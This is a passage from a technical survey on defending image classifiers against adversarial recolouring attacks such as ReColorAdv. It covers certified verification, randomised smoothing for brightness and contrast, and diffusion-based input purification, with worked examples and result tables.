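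Hsiung and colleagues did not test GAT against ReColorAdv. GAT's four colour controls cannot lighten reds without changing greens, so its training images omit many of the changes ReColorAdv can make. Training on Zhao and colleagues' colour curves gave little protection against ReColorAdv, but GAT might do better because it also trains on ℓ∞ noise, and protection from that training carries over to ReColorAdv more reliably.

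## Certified guarantees and input cleaning

Robust accuracy measured with an attack is only an upper bound, while certification gives a lower bound by proving that no change within a stated set alters the label a classifier gives a particular image. Researchers have certified classifiers against changes of hue, brightness and contrast, but apparently not against a free colour function such as ReColorAdv's.

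Input cleaning passes each image through another model to remove whatever an attacker has added, then gives the result to the unchanged classifier. It can work well against faint noise, but there is little evidence that it works against recolouring.

### Bounding the network over a range of shifts

A verifier calculates limits on the classifier's outputs that hold for a whole range of hue shifts. Testing the shifts one degree at a time would prove nothing about the angles in between.

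Take a toy classifier that looks at two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and whose margin between the correct label and the runner-up is 5x₁ − 4x₂. For the image (0.6, 0.5) the margin is 1. If a brightness shift adds b to both pixels, the margin becomes

$$5(0.6 + b) - 4(0.5 + b) = 1 + b$$

For every b between −0.2 and 0.2, the margin is at least 0.8, so no shift in that range changes the label. An ordinary ℓ∞ verifier would treat the two pixels as independent, so it would have to allow for the first falling to 0.4 while the second rises to 0.7. The margin would then be −0.8, and the proof would fail.

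Semantify-NN, the method of Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, preserves the link between pixels by adding a layer in front of the network. The layer takes the size of the shift as its input and produces the altered image. Hue suits this approach because each RGB value follows a path of straight lines as the hue turns. For a fully saturated colour, with the colour wheel running from 0 to 6, the red value is

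$$\phi_R(h) = 1 - \sigma(h-1) + \sigma(h-2) + \sigma(h-4) - \sigma(h-5)$$

Here σ is the ReLU function, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. ReLU is a standard part of neural networks, so existing verifiers can process the extra layer like any other.

These verifiers put straight-line limits above and below each ReLU, and the limits are loose when the input range is wide. Mohapatra and colleagues also prove that any result such a verifier establishes in one pass for a set of images holds for all averages of those images. Opposite hues of equal lightness and saturation average to grey, so a single proof covering half a turn of hue would also have to hold for a greyscale copy of the picture. The researchers avoid this by splitting the range into short pieces and verifying each separately.

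The table gives average results for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The first three numeric columns show how large a change each method could certify, and the last shows the smallest harmful change found by a grid search. Saturation and lightness run from 0 to 1.

| Change | Pixels treated separately | Extra layer | Extra layer, range split | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue (degrees) | 2.8 | 23.7 | 107.6 | 117.8 |
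| Saturation | 0.019 | 0.169 | 0.389 | 0.404 |
| Lightness | 0.002 | 0.080 | 0.273 | 0.303 |

When the range is split, the certified changes are nearly as large as the harmful ones, so better proofs could certify only slightly larger changes. But the tests considered one randomly chosen wrong label per image, and a smaller shift might make the network choose a different wrong label. The CIFAR-10 networks were also weak, with 60% to 70% accuracy on unaltered images.

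### Randomised smoothing: a brightness example

Randomised smoothing works with larger networks because it needs only their predicted labels. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) applies it to the parameter of an image transformation. For brightness, the smoothed classifier makes many copies of an image, adds a random amount b to every value in each copy, and returns the label that the underlying network gives most often. It draws one b per copy from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

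Suppose σ is 0.4, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the network labels 90% of the copies "cat". If an attacker brightens the image by a before submitting it, each copy is the original with its brightness shifted by a + b. The attack therefore only moves the centre of the bell curve from 0 to a.

The worst case for the defender is that all the network's mistakes lie at the bright end. The brightest 10% of copies are those with shifts above 0.51, so in this case the network answers "cat" below 0.51 and something else above it. As the attacker raises a, the share of "cat" votes falls:

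| Attacker's shift a | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes for "cat" | 90% | 78% | 61% | 50% |

"Cat" therefore keeps its majority for every shift smaller than 0.51, in either direction. In general, if the winning label has a share of at least p_A and no other label has more than p_B, the certified radius is

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.4, certifying a shift of 0.4 requires the correct label on just over 84% of copies if a single rival takes the rest.

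Li and colleagues estimated the shares from 100,000 copies of each image, with a statistical error rate of 0.1%, so the guarantee is very likely but not certain to hold.

The argument also requires that brightening by a and then by b has the same effect as brightening once by a + b. Clipping breaks this rule. For example, a pixel of 0.8 raised by 0.4, clipped to 1 and then lowered by 0.4 ends at 0.6 instead of 0.8. Li and colleagues certify brightness changes without clipping, but an ordinary image file cannot store a value above 1, so their guarantee does not strictly cover a saved photograph whose bright areas have been clipped. The Semantify-NN layer for brightness and contrast does include clipping.

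Gamma correction avoids the problem because raising a number between 0 and 1 to a positive power keeps it in that range. Applying two corrections in a row multiplies their exponents, and *Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing over Multiplicative Parameters of Input Transformations* (2021) adapts smoothing to this rule. It also allows for the small rounding errors that arise because image files store each colour at a limited number of levels.

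### Certified accuracies for brightness and contrast

Adding contrast gives the attacker a second parameter. Li and colleagues write the combined change as e^k(x + b), where b changes the brightness and k the contrast. Applying (k₁, b₁) and then (k₂, b₂) gives

$$e^{k_1+k_2}\big(x + b_1 + e^{-k_1}b_2\big)$$

The contrast parameters add, but the first contrast change rescales the second brightness change. The proof therefore needs an extra step to account for the altered spread of the brightness noise.

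The table shows results as percentages for 500 test images from each dataset. Brightness may change by up to 0.4, which is 102 on the 0–255 scale, and contrast by up to 40%. "Attacked" is the lowest accuracy under the random and adaptive attacks that the researchers tried.

| Change | Dataset | Smoothed, certified | Smoothed, attacked | Ordinary, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | CIFAR-10 | 87.0 | 87.2 | 42.6 |
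| Brightness | ImageNet | 70.0 | 70.4 | 18.4 |
| Brightness and contrast | CIFAR-10 | 82.4 | 85.8 | 9.6 |
| Brightness and contrast | ImageNet | 61.4 | 68.4 | 0.0 |

For brightness on CIFAR-10, the certified and attacked accuracies differ by one image out of 500, so the true accuracy is known almost exactly. The defence also lowers accuracy on clean images only slightly. On ImageNet, the classifier smoothed for brightness was 72.2% accurate on clean images, compared with 74.4% for the ordinary one. Some of the benefit probably comes from training the underlying networks on randomly altered images.

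In *GSmooth*, Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022) obtained nearly the same certified accuracy for brightness and contrast on CIFAR-10 (82.5%), and 42.3% on CIFAR-100. Their main contribution is a way to certify changes that have no convenient formula, such as pixelation. They train a second network to imitate the change, add random noise inside that network as well as to the parameters, and reduce the certified radius to allow for errors in the imitation. *General Lipschitz* (2023) reports the best certificates for most of the transformations it tested, including gamma correction combined with contrast.

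### Why a free colour function is harder to certify

*Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (2022) comes closest to a certificate for a free colour function. It covers a colour shift with three parameters, which multiplies the red, green and blue channels by separate amounts and then divides everything by the largest resulting value. The division prevents clipping, but it also cancels any change that multiplies all three channels equally, so only two of the parameters are independent. The attacker can make the whole picture redder but cannot lighten the reds without also changing the purples. The guarantee also applies to accuracy over a distribution of images, not to the label of each image.

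ReColorAdv's colour functions do not combine as smoothing requires, because applying two in a row can give a function that the lattice cannot store. Suppose a one-dimensional lattice stores new shades for 0, 0.5 and 1, and the attack raises 0.5 to 0.6 while leaving the ends fixed. The function is two straight lines that meet at 0.5. Applying it twice produces bends at about 0.42 and at 0.5, but the lattice has no point at 0.42. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, describe a similar obstacle for rotation, where interpolation and rounding prevent two successive rotations from exactly matching a single rotation.

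GSmooth's imitation network might get round this, but the number of parameters would still be a problem. The certified radius limits the combined ℓ2 length of all the parameter changes. A CIFAR-10 image can use up to 8,192 points of the CIELUV lattice, or 24,576 stored values. If each value moves by the cap of 0.06, their combined length is about 9.4. Even if the network labelled 99% of the random copies correctly, the basic smoothing formula would need noise with a standard deviation of about 4 to certify that length. The scaled colour range is only 1 wide, so such noise would replace the picture's colours with random ones. Hao and colleagues cite earlier work that found a similar difficulty in smoothing against ℓ∞ noise in images with many pixels.

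Bounding the network directly would be difficult because of the large set of colour functions involved, although the attack is simple to represent in RGB. For a given image, the interpolation weights are fixed, so each new colour is a weighted sum of the stored colours. The whole attack could then become one linear layer in front of the classifier, simpler than the layer for hue. But ReColorAdv's smoothness limit is only a penalty, so the proof would have to cover every colour function within the cap. That cap is 0.1 in RGB, or about 25/255, compared with 0.06 in CIELUV. On an image with widely spread colours, this allows almost as much freedom as independent noise of the same size on every pixel.

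A verifier would have a smaller set of recolourings to check if the attack were restricted by a strict limit on smoothness, like Laidlaw and Feizi's ε_smooth, or to a colour curve with a few pieces, as in the attacks of Zhao and colleagues. A certificate obtained under either restriction would not cover ReColorAdv in its published form.

### Cleaning images with a diffusion model

DiffPure, from Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, cleans an image by adding noise to it and then having a diffusion model remove the noise. An ordinary classifier labels the result. If x_a is the attacked image and z is random noise with standard deviation 1, the noisy image is

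$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,z$$

The setting t* runs from 0 to 1, and α falls from 1 towards 0 as t* rises. For ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, the researchers used t* = 0.1. With the usual noise schedule for such models, this makes α about 0.90. The standard deviation of the noise is then about 41 on the 0–255 scale, five times the usual ℓ∞ bound.

*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) explains that too little noise leaves the attack in place and too much removes the content of the picture. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) reviews later methods, including one that starts from pure noise and uses the attacked image only as a guide. This removes the need to choose the noise level t*, but the guidance that carries over the picture's content could also carry over its altered colours.

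### Why a tint can survive the noise

Suppose one attack raises and lowers neighbouring red values by 8 in a fine pattern, and another raises every red value by 15. On a single pixel, noise of 41 hides both changes. Averaging over all 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image reduces the noise to about 1.3, so the tint of 15 stands out clearly, while the fine pattern cancels out.

A program designed to detect that exact pattern could still do so under the noise. A diffusion model, however, is trained on ordinary photographs, which rarely contain such patterns but often have a warm or cool cast, so the image it reconstructs will tend to lose the pattern and keep the tint.

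DiffPure's theory does not guarantee that cleaning removes a recolouring. Nie and colleagues prove that clean and attacked images become statistically more alike as noise is added. The theorem covers recoloured images too, but it does not establish how fast the difference shrinks, and enough noise to hide a broad tint would also hide much of the picture. A second theorem limits the distance between the cleaned image and the original to the size of the attacker's change plus two terms that grow with t*, the diffusion time that sets how much noise is added. Since this limit is never smaller than the change itself, it cannot show that cleaning removes any of that change.

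### Tests with attacked and recoloured images

Nie and colleagues let the attacker optimise through the cleaning step. They computed gradients through the whole diffusion process and averaged them over 20 random runs, because the noise differs each time. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-50 with DiffPure kept 70.0% accuracy under ℓ∞ noise, 70.9% under ℓ2 noise and 55.0% under StAdv. The self-measured version of PAT kept 30.2%, 34.9% and 46.4% respectively.

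These settings came from Laidlaw and colleagues, who also tested ReColorAdv on CIFAR-10, but Nie and colleagues left ReColorAdv out of their DiffPure comparison. They concede that diffusion models are sensitive to image colours and that DiffPure cannot defend against "color-related corruptions".

The results for diffusion-based cleaning against noise may also be too favourable. *ADBM* (2024) attacked it using PGD with full gradients, many steps and many random runs. Accuracy on 512 CIFAR-10 images was between 41.0% and 45.8%, depending on how the diffusion model removed the noise.

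In *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses*, Chen and Lu (2025) tested input cleaning on a recoloured version of ImageNet that they had made, and found that diffusion-based cleaners were particularly sensitive to the colour changes. Their explanation is that classifiers often train on randomly recoloured images, while diffusion models usually do not. A diffusion model may therefore make an unusually coloured picture more like its own training images and harder for the classifier to recognise.

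Their alternative, MAEP, is a network trained to turn attacked images back into the originals. It changes clean ImageNet photographs much less than DiffPure does. The published image-quality scores correspond to typical pixel errors of about 5 for MAEP and 14 for DiffPure, on a 0–255 scale.

But the colours in this test were not chosen to fool a classifier, so the test measures whether cleaning harms recoloured pictures that are not attacks. A cleaner that leaves colours alone does well on such a test, but it would probably let a ReColorAdv image through almost unchanged. Chen and Lu also studied attacks made without regard to the cleaner. Yuan and colleagues likewise tested the HGD denoising network on Natural Color Fool images made without regard to it.

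There appears to be no published test in which an attacker optimises a recolouring through a diffusion cleaner. Such a test is feasible because ReColorAdv needs only the gradient for each pixel value, which DiffPure's own evaluation method computes. The main obstacle is the amount of computation, since 300 search steps with 20 random runs each would require 6,000 passes through the cleaner per image.
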